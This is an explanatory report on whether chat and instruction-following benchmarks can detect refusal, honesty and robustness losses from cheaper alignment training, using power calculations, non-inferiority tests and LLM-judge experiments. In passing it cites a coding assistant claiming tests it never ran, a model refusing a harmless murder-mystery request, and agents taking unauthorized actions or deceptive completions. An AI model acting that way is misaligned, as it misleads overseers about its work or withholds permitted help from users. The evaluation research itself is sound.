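# Whether instruction-following benchmarks can detect what cheaper alignment training dropped

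## Alignment training, its cheaper versions and the usual benchmarks

In alignment training, developers turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and does not mislead its users. This takes a lot of data, computing power and human labour, so developers keep looking for cheaper methods, which use less of at least one of these.

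Suppose a team finds an alignment training recipe that needs a fiftieth of the data. The team gives several hundred prompts to the old model and the new one, and has a third model judge which answer is better. The judge prefers the new model's answer on half the prompts, so the win rate is 50%, a tie. This is decent evidence that users will find the new model about as useful on prompts like those. But to decide whether to ship it, the team also needs to know whether it still refuses what the old model refused, and whether it is still honest and hard to trick. It is much less clear that the win rate is evidence of those things.

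Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) observed in *Style Outweighs Substance* that many papers on alignment methods report results only or mainly on three chat benchmarks (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard), and that some of their abstracts still claim a reduction in harm.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model holds a lot of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write that a base model asked a question tends to repeat it, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a way people wouldn't want to read.

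Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) handles most of that. Developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The next stage is preference optimisation, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher.

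This process makes a model safer only if developers add training for safety. They write SFT examples in which the assistant declines a request and explains why. They also pay red-teamers to try to get harmful answers out of the model, then use the transcripts in further training. Some train a separate reward model for safety, as Meta did for Llama-2-Chat in 2023, reasoning that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict. Each of these steps costs money, and a model can chat well without them.

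### Where the cheaper recipes save

Many cheaper versions of alignment training are based on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of good examples should be enough to align it.

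Lin and colleagues took answers from an aligned Llama 2 model and checked, token by token, what the base model would have produced at the same point. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's top prediction, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the tokens that changed were stylistic, such as "Thank" or "However", but they also included tokens that open a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot". So alignment training may change only a small part of a model's behaviour, and that part includes refusals. A cheaper recipe for reproducing those changes could get the politeness right but the refusals wrong.

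**Small curated datasets** follow most directly from the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on exactly 1,000 examples, most of them from question-and-answer forums and how-to sites, with no preference optimisation. Human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Thirteen of the examples showed the assistant rejecting a harmful request in whole or in part. A set this small contains refusals only if someone deliberately includes them, and ordinary quality filters tend to remove them. For example, Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, a sensible rule for a technical forum but one that would remove most refusals from chat logs.

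**Synthetic data** avoids the need to pay human writers, because a language model produces both the prompts and the answers. Human red-team data may be lost as a result. People who are trying to break a model come up with odd framings and requests that escalate gradually. A model asked for "diverse user requests" is unlikely to produce many of those, particularly if its own training discourages it from writing harmful requests.

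**Distillation** means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, and it often overlaps with the use of synthetic data. Stanford trained Alpaca in 2023 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Distillation is much cheaper because the student gets some benefit from the teacher's expensive training without repeating it. However, the student benefits only from the answers it is trained on. If the prompts are all ordinary ones, the teacher has no reason to refuse any of them, so the student's data contains no refusals.

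**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains without a reward model. In RLHF, the assistant repeatedly produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant based on the scores. DPO instead uses a fixed set of answer pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Without a reward model, developers lose the obvious place to add a separate safety reward. They can still include safety comparisons in the answer pairs, but nothing in basic DPO penalises a new kind of harmful answer that the model starts to give during training.

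**Low-rank adapters (LoRA)** save memory and computing power by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. A team could train an adapter on a full safety dataset, so the method doesn't itself remove any part of alignment training. The risk comes from how people use it. Training costs so little that a small company can adapt an already aligned model to its own customer-support tickets, which seldom contain refusals that would preserve the model's earlier behaviour.

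**Alignment by prompt alone** skips training. URIAL, proposed by Lin and colleagues, puts a system prompt and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before every user request. Responses to anything the prompt does not cover depend on the base model. One of the three examples answers a morally loaded question about torturing a friend who stole money. When the researchers used eight examples instead of three, including an additional one on safety, a small Llama 2 base model's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 out of 5, but its scores for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement all fell. With so few examples, a single one can apparently matter a good deal.

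### The three properties at risk

*Refusal calibration* means refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A model can fail at either, and refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Lin and colleagues give an example in which Llama-2-70b-chat would not suggest a twist for a murder mystery. That model had been through full RLHF, so full RLHF does not guarantee good calibration either.

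*Honesty* means not asserting what the model does not believe. A coding assistant that reports running tests it never ran is dishonest, even if the tests would have passed. Honesty differs from accuracy, which is whether the answer is true, but the two are hard to distinguish in practice. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered that it had not, while its base model, given the URIAL prompt, correctly named Meta. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to forgetting during fine-tuning, which would make it a failure of accuracy. If the tuned model still knew the fact and asserted the opposite, it would be a failure of honesty, and we cannot tell which it was from the answer alone. Feuer and colleagues measure honesty with tests of world knowledge and acknowledge that these do not cover all of it.

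*Robustness* means keeping safe behaviour when requests are reworded, unusual or adversarial. LIMA refused to give a celebrity's address when asked, but it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when a prompt's malicious intent was implicit. Someone who tested only blunt requests would have overestimated the model's safety.

### How the usual scores work

Teams most often run chat benchmarks, where a person or an LLM judge picks the better answer, and instruction-following tests that a program can score. In this report, "general benchmarks" refers to both, as opposed to safety tests such as XSTest.

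MT-Bench is the oldest of the LLM-judged chat benchmarks covered here. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. None of the categories concerns harmful requests. One question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 either grades a single answer or picks the better of two. The researchers found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, which did a lot to make LLM judges accepted.

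AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. One example, from the *AlpacaEval2.0* page in the documentation for the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, is a request for famous actors who started out on Broadway. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all the instructions, times 100, so a model compared with itself gets 50.

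The raw version has a well-known weakness for long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the baseline model to be concise and saw its win rate drop to 22.9%; when they asked for as much detail as possible, it went up to 64.3%. Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's preference:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

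The model term represents the model's general quality, and the instruction term represents the difficulty of each prompt. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. After fitting these terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how the model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. It helps to check which version a team has run, because EvalScope supports only the uncorrected one.

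Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by human votes. A visitor to the website types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). There is no fixed list of prompts. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength ξ and sets the probability that model A beats model B at 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)). Equal strengths mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one unit means about 73%. The paper also reports that a moderation filter flagged 3% of users' requests as unsafe, so only a small share of the votes can have had much to do with refusing dangerous requests.

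The site has changed a lot since then. It took the name Arena in January 2026, when Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, introduced "style control", an optional adjustment for answer length and for headers, bold type and lists. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the rankings have included votes from ordinary one-model chats since May 2026. The site converts these votes into comparisons, and they lean towards longer and harder prompts. In July the company added a factuality ranking, off by default, in which fact-checks of the models' claims carry a weight of 25%. Arena said it did this because human preference and factuality turned out to be largely independent. In October it added an Alignment Index based on sessions in which models act as agents. Its three signals are unauthorized actions, false attribution and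 deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). The index is a separate leaderboard, so a high place in the ordinary text ranking does not imply a good result on it.

Arena-Hard is meant to reproduce Chatbot Arena's rankings without human voters. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4 Turbo rate them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled 500 from the topics that scored well. One of these, reproduced on EvalScope's *ArenaHard* page, asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as plain text. For each prompt, a judge model writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the answers swapped. A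 Bradley–Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate with a confidence interval. The whole evaluation costs about $20. The researchers also removed offensive content from the prompts, which probably took out some of the requests that a model ought to refuse.

The newer Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* page lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges. Changing the judge matters because LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, as Arena found in September 2026.

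*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that needs no judge. Its 541 prompts use 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The benchmark reports the share of individual instructions that the model followed and the share of prompts on which it followed all of them, each in a strict and a loose version. The loose version also checks the answer with its first line, last line or asterisks removed, in case an opening such as "Sure, here it is" made an otherwise correct response fail.

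IFEval was still in use in 2026, and its scores don't always rise with those on other benchmarks. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that small, carefully selected training sets improved results on knowledge and answer quality but brought no such gain on IFEval, where training on the full dataset did best. IFEval also has successors. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) names FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench as benchmarks with more varied and complicated constraints, while *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with the habits a model picks up in training.

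IFEval is precise, but it doesn't check whether an answer is correct or helpful. One of its sample prompts is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so an answer that named the wrong person would pass, and so would a refusal to answer.

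## What a benchmark needs in order to notice a loss

Suppose a cheaper training recipe makes a model worse at refusing harmful requests. A benchmark can detect this loss only if it meets three requirements. Its prompts must test refusal, so that a model that has kept the ability responds differently from one that has lost it. Its scoring must count that difference. And it must have enough prompts to distinguish the change in score from chance.

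A benchmark can miss a loss because of its prompts, its scoring, or both, depending on the property. IFEval fails on both for refusals. The formatting rules that Zhou and colleagues chose give a model little reason to refuse, and the scoring program would pass weapon-making instructions that met the word limit.

The prompts are less of a problem for testing honesty, because chat benchmarks contain plenty of factual questions and a model can make up an answer to any of them. But a judge that doesn't know the correct answer may well mistake a confident invention for a good one. Robustness is harder to test with these benchmarks, because ordinary chat prompts include hardly any attempts to trick the model.

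AlpacaEval's prompts are so mild that some researchers use them as examples of harmless requests. *SafeSteer* (2026), which proposes a cheaper form of safety training, uses all 805 as harmless prompts to test for over-refusal. *Safety Game* (2025) ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard, on candidate answers to AlpacaEval prompts, and the classifier mostly gave them a 0.1% to 4% probability of being unsafe.

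### Estimating the change in the win rate

Suppose a judge compares the new model's answers directly with the old model's. If the two models differ in only one property, then roughly:

change in win rate = share of prompts that evoke the property × change in behaviour on those prompts × effect of that change on the judge's verdict

The last factor is how much the model's chance of winning rises when it gives the good response instead of the bad one. Prompts that don't evoke the property contribute nothing, because both models answer them equally well.

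Suppose a benchmark has 805 prompts, as AlpacaEval does, and 2% of them (about 16) call for a refusal. Suppose also that the old model correctly refuses 95% of these and the new model 75%, and that a correct refusal adds 0.5 to the new model's chance of winning. That is about the most it can add in a head-to-head comparison, because when the old model refuses, a judge that always prefers refusals gives the new model a 0.5 chance if it also refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The new model's win rate then changes by 0.02 × (−0.20) × 0.5 = −0.002, a fall of 0.2 percentage points.

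A fall of 0.2 points is smaller than the changes chance alone typically causes in the score. For 805 independent verdicts that are equally likely to go either way, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an average, is about √(0.25/805), or 1.8 points. The fall is about a ninth of that. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.002² prompts, or about 490,000. AlpacaEval has about one six-hundredth of that number.

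Suppose the team instead writes 200 requests that all call for a refusal, and counts the refusals. The full 20-point fall now shows up in the score. The standard error of the difference between the two models is √(0.95 × 0.05/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or 3.4 points, so the fall is nearly six standard errors. The team would be very unlikely to miss it, even with only a quarter as many prompts.

The 2% is a guess, but it is roughly right for open-ended chat. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, classified the answers in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that 2.6% were refusals on ethical grounds. For AlpacaEval, 2% is probably too high.

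The same formula gives a rough idea of which losses a win rate could detect. The numbers in this table are again assumptions, and the standard error is still 1.8 points.

| Assumed change in the model | Relevant prompts | Change in good behaviour | Effect on verdict | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals fall from 95% to 75% | 2% | −20 points | +0.5 | −0.2 points |
| Correct refusals fall from 95% to zero | 2% | −95 points | +0.5 | −0.95 points |
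| Answers free of made-up facts fall from 95% to 85%, and the judge rarely notices | 20% | −10 points | +0.05 | −0.1 points |
| The model starts refusing 5% of ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | −5 points | +0.5 | −2.5 points |

A model that had stopped refusing altogether would lose less than one point, about half a standard error. Over-refusal of ordinary prompts is much easier to detect because nearly every prompt tests for it. In *SafeSteer*, a teacher model steered towards refusing turned down nearly all of the AlpacaEval prompts, which any win rate would have shown. But a model that over-refuses usually does so on requests that only sound dangerous. Llama-2-70b-chat, for example, would not suggest a twist for a murder mystery. General benchmarks contain few such requests.

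Running 490,000 prompts would reduce the random error, but the formula also assumes that nothing else about the model has changed, and a new recipe nearly always changes the style of the answers. Dubois and colleagues moved an uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by more than 40 points just by changing how much detail they asked for. A style effect one two-hundredth as large would hide the 0.2-point fall, however many prompts the team used.

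### When the score goes up

If the judge instead prefers compliance to the correct refusal, the effect on the verdict is −0.5, and the same loss of refusals changes the win rate by 0.02 × (−0.20) × (−0.5) = +0.002. The less safe model then scores 0.2 percentage points higher. Adding prompts would only make the team more confident that the new model was better.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch found that refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons on Chatbot Arena, while normal answers won 36%. Voters were more tolerant of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. LLM judges penalize refusals less than human voters do.

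Companies that check a new model against user engagement may also miss a loss. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations that began with nearly identical risky prompts, where the same model happened to refuse one user and answer another, and checked whether each user sent another message. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no distinguishable effect. The prompts came from the riskier end of the logs, and the largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so the numbers may not apply to current models. Still, if a cheaper recipe removed some refusals, engagement would be more likely to rise than fall.

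### Detecting a loss and certifying its absence

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally safe, because a small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two models. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, likewise notes that failing to find a difference between medical treatments does not establish that they are equivalent.

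Medical researchers face this problem because they often want to replace a treatment with a simpler one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure that should work about as well as the standard one. In such cases, researchers use a non-inferiority test. They first declare a margin, the largest loss they would accept, and then test whether the new treatment is worse by less than that. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because researchers assume that the loss is at least as large as the margin until the data rule it out, instead of assuming that there is no difference until the data show one.

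*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* recommends that researchers specify and justify the margin before the trial, and that they set it smaller than the benefit the standard treatment has already shown over a placebo. Otherwise a useless treatment could pass. For alignment training, the nearest thing to a placebo is a model without the safety training. If full training raised correct refusals from 60% to 95%, a team using a margin of 35 points could lose the entire gain and still call the new model non-inferior. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims about compressed models and found none with a margin declared in advance.

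This rule works poorly for win rates. In the example above, losing every correct refusal would lower the win rate by only 0.95 points. A team that set a margin of one point would therefore accept a model that refused nothing. The team would need about 15,500 prompts to run even that test.

*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical tests, explains that a trial may find no difference because its sample is too small or because it lacks assay sensitivity, meaning that it couldn't have detected a real difference. A general benchmark can have both problems. A larger sample doesn't provide assay sensitivity, which requires prompts that evoke the property and scoring that counts it.

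One practical check is to run the benchmark on a model known to have lost the property, such as a copy the team has trained to stop refusing. If the score hardly moves, the benchmark can't show that a cheaper training method kept the refusals.

### How many items a certificate takes

Suppose the team has a suitable test, in which each item is a request that a model either passes or fails. The team gives both models the same items and compares their results item by item. Churn is the share of items on which the two results differ, in either direction. If the test has 1,000 items, and the new model fails 50 that the old one passed and passes 50 that the old one failed, the score doesn't change but churn is 10%.

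Churn of this kind is common. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, each on a single task, and found that the median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models still got different items right. Churn can matter for safety even when the refusal score stays the same, as it would if a new model started giving instructions for a dangerous chemical and stopped giving out a celebrity's address.

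Churn also determines how many items the team needs. An item scores +1 if only the new model passes, −1 if only the old one passes, and 0 if they agree. If the models are equally good overall, the average score is zero and the variance of one item's score equals the churn, because each disagreement contributes 1 and each agreement 0. With n independent items, the standard error of the average is √(churn/n).

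The team declares the new model non-inferior if its observed loss plus 1.645 standard errors is still less than the margin. The number 1.645 cuts off 5% of a normal distribution on one side, so a model that is worse by exactly the margin passes only 5% of the time. The team also wants a model that is equally good to pass 80% of the time. Since 80% of a normal distribution lies above −0.842, the margin has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives:

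n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √churn / margin)²

With 10% churn and a margin of 2 points, the team needs about 1,550 items. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many, about 6,200. The formula assumes no true difference, which *Through the looking glass* describes as the usual assumption in planning such trials. If the new model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point of the 2-point margin remains, so the team again needs about 6,200 items.

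Singh applies this formula to two-sided equivalence, where the new model must be neither worse nor better than the old one by more than the margin. But in a two-sided test, an equally good model can fail by chance in either direction. Keeping the total risk of this at 20% means allowing 10% in each direction, which changes the number in the formula from 0.842 to 1.282. Shieh makes this adjustment for a true difference of zero. The example then requires about 2,140 items. With 1,550, an equally good model would pass about 60% of the time instead of 80%.

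The one-sided version is usually right for cheaper alignment training, since nobody minds if the new model is safer. The team can therefore use Singh's published sample sizes unchanged, as long as it reads them as non-inferiority figures. Refusal calibration needs two such tests, one on harmful requests and one on harmless ones. In a single combined score, refusing fewer harmless requests could offset answering more harmful ones.

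For IFEval, Singh gives a median requirement of 800 items at a 2-point margin, or about 1,110 for two-sided equivalence after the correction. IFEval's 541 prompts would be enough for a one-sided margin of about 2.4 points at the same level of churn, so the shortfall is modest. But the median comes from only eight comparisons, all involving compressed copies of a model, with a median churn of 5.2%. A model trained with a different recipe probably differs from the old one on more items, and the required number of items doubles when churn doubles. Meeting the requirement would show only that the new model does about as well on IFEval.

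Singh's method needs items that a model either passes or fails, so it doesn't directly cover an LLM judge's graded verdicts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula. For each question, the team subtracts one model's score from the other's. The standard error of the average difference is then:

√(variance of the differences / n)

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes the variation they share. Without this step, the team would have to treat the results as two unrelated samples, which usually makes the error bars wider than necessary.

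Pairing helps, but it would not make the win rate in the earlier example precise enough. Suppose both models are compared with a fixed third model, and the verdicts on them have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, which is very high. Pairing would reduce the standard error of the difference from about 2.5 points to about 0.8, still four times the 0.2 points the team is looking for.

Miller's formula for detecting a difference resembles the one for certification, but it uses 1.96 because the difference could be in either direction. With a variance of 1/9 for the question-level differences, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Sampling several answers to each question can help when the test set is small. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced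 the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Extra answers make the result for each prompt more precise, but they don't measure performance on kinds of request that are missing from the test.

All these formulas assume the questions are independent, which they often aren't. When Miller allowed for groups of related questions in DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large. Safety tests can have the same problem, because researchers often write many versions of one request.

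### Rare harms

A fall in refusals from 95% to 75% is easy to detect with the right prompts, but finding out whether a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests is much harder. A team testing for such rare failures often finds no harmful answers, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out what that result proves.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, the chance of a clean run, with no harmful answers on n independent prompts, is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299 prompts to bring this chance below 5%. A clean run also gives an upper limit on the harm rate, roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean run on it puts the limit at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

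Kaur also asks how far a clean run should change someone's mind. Suppose a team is unsure whether the harm rate is 1% or half of that. After a clean run of n prompts, the odds of the higher rate shrink by a factor of (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. It takes 138 prompts to halve the odds and 458 to cut them to a tenth. These numbers are well within reach, but they grow about tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer:

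| Harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds of the higher rate | Prompts for under 5% chance of a clean run | Prompts to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A model that answers 1 in 1,000 prompts harmfully has a 59% chance of completing AdvBench without a harmful answer. If a team can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

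By the same arithmetic, general benchmarks can have too few relevant prompts to rule out a substantial harm rate. Suppose someone read the new model's answers to the 16 relevant prompts in the AlpacaEval example and found nothing harmful. This would fix the scoring, since the reader would be counting harmful answers directly. But with only 16 prompts, the upper limit on the harm rate would still be about 17%.

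Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than setting a limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculated the probability that each of eight existing safety suites would detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It ranged from 14.9% for a set the size of XSTest's 250 safe prompts to 59.3% for a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, not on the suites' quality. XSTest's safe prompts measure over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither could detect this change by counting harmful answers. A team replacing an alignment recipe may do better to set a limit on the new model's harm rate than to try to show that the model matches the old one.

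These calculations also assume that the scorer detects every harmful answer, which automated safety judges don't always do. Related prompts reduce the information here too. If a test has 25 versions of each request, and the results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, then 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Adaptive red-teaming, in which people or programs change their approach in response to the model's answers, can sometimes avoid the need for huge numbers of prompts. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A team would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get the same evidence if unsafe models responded harmfully to 0.1% of them and safe models to 0.05%. But the whole campaign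 counts as one trial, even if it involves hundreds of messages, and the team has to know how often it succeeds against both kinds of model. If an attack nearly always works on safe models too, the team learns very little when it fails.

The test prompts may also differ from what users will send. Kaur compared the safety tests AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That isn't necessarily a fault, because most of those queries were ordinary requests and the tests are meant to resemble attacks. But a run with no harmful responses puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

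## Experiments on what automated judges reward

It is hard to guess how much one feature of an answer affects an automated judge's score, but researchers can measure it. They keep the tested model fixed and change either its answers or the instructions to the judge. If they change one feature of every answer and the score falls, the size of the fall shows how much weight the judge gives that feature.

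### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer and colleagues first examined which qualities go together with a high score on Arena-Hard. They rewrote the judge's instructions so that it compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and also gave an overall verdict. Most of the models they tested were versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training. For each criterion, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores on it and their overall scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

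The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. One fine-tuned 8B model, whose answers the researchers describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above GPT-4.

It is tempting to read these correlations as weights, and to conclude that judges care about safety somewhat less than correctness. But most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. Suppose a judge's overall score is

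style score + w × safety score

where w is the weight on safety. If two models have the same safety score, the safety terms cancel, and the difference between the models is the same whether w is 0 or 100. A judge that ignores safety and a judge that cares about little else would then produce the same ranking. Nor does the correlation of 0.73 reveal w, because a correlation ignores the size of the differences. Safety scores of 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 correlate perfectly with overall scores of 20, 40 and 60. To find out how a judge treats an unsafe answer, someone has to show it one.

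The figure for style has a different problem. A judge may form an overall impression first and then choose a style score to match, so the score could correlate with the verdict even if style didn't influence it.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found signs that judges do blur the criteria together. They used the same five criteria on Arena-Hard and explicitly told the judges not to mix them, yet for most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. But the five scores carried little more information than one, and a good safety score from such a judge may mostly reflect the answer's overall quality.

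The researchers also tried to predict each overall verdict from the five criterion scores. The criteria left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Yet they explained nearly all the variation in the final Arena-Hard ranking. The researchers argue that the ranking hides the judges' inconsistency. A more generous reading is that averaging over 500 prompts cancels random variation, though it would not remove a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

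Judges handled safety worst of all the criteria. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of its judgments, often writing "Safety: N/A", compared with 0.1% for correctness. The researchers count these as failures, but "N/A" is arguably the right answer for a coding question. GPT-4o mini gave a safety score almost every time on the same benchmark, so its scores alone would not have revealed that many of the prompts had nothing to do with safety.

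### Faults planted in the answers

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues made four altered versions of their top-scoring model's answers, each with one kind of fault planted in every answer. GPT-4o mini wrote three of the versions, with instructions not to change or remove any factual claim. For the fourth, the researchers added factual errors themselves, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to one that it never does. GPT-4o mini also judged the altered answers, because it cost less than the usual judge.

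| Version | Change to every answer | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact altered | 13% |
| Concise | Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | An obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

If the original answers scored 40, the wrong ones would score about 35 and the sarcastic ones less than 2. Suppose a cheaper training recipe adds a serious error to one answer in ten instead of every answer. If the loss is proportional, the score falls by about half a point. Arena-Hard's 95% confidence intervals can be several points wide, so a team would probably not notice the drop.

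The comparison between the faults isn't entirely fair, because sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer, whereas the factual error affects one claim. Most users would dislike a sarcastic assistant too. The compressed answers may have lost useful explanation even if they kept every factual claim. The 13% figure also doesn't show whether the judge missed the errors or detected them and gave them little weight. A more knowledgeable judge would fix only the first problem.

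The experiment also covers only one benchmark, one model's answers and one small judge from 2024. None of the four rewrites made an answer unsafe, turned a refusal into compliance or turned compliance into a refusal, so the results are direct evidence about accuracy and tone but only suggestive about refusals.

### Newer judges and factual errors

Newer judges are much better at spotting wrong answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models released up to March 2026. One test was JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers where one is objectively correct. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the planted-fault experiment, picked the correct answer in 68% of the pairs, when guessing would get about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both picked it in about 96%. So the 13% penalty for a factual error may well be larger with a current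 judge, although nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with one.

On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, the same judges scored similarly. GPT-4o mini agreed with people 81% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%, a gap of 4 points, compared with 29 points in recognising correct answers. A team that chose its judge by agreement with people could easily choose one that misses errors.

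Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, controlled the planted errors more tightly. They had GPT-4o expand correct answers to exam-style questions in medicine, law, maths and other subjects into short explanations, then write a flawed version of each, which gave 2,092 pairs. Each flaw was an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omission. They also made a polished version of each pair, and another in which padding roughly doubled the length of the flawed answer. Most of the seven judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 90% on most conditions.

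These results show that a judge can find an error when two answers differ in little else. They are weaker evidence about ordinary chat benchmarks, where answers also differ in tone, length and completeness. The padded pairs are closer to those conditions, because the judge has to prefer the shorter answer. On this test, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart across 245 hard items. The usual gap is smaller, because the researchers chose items that at least one of the judges had got wrong.

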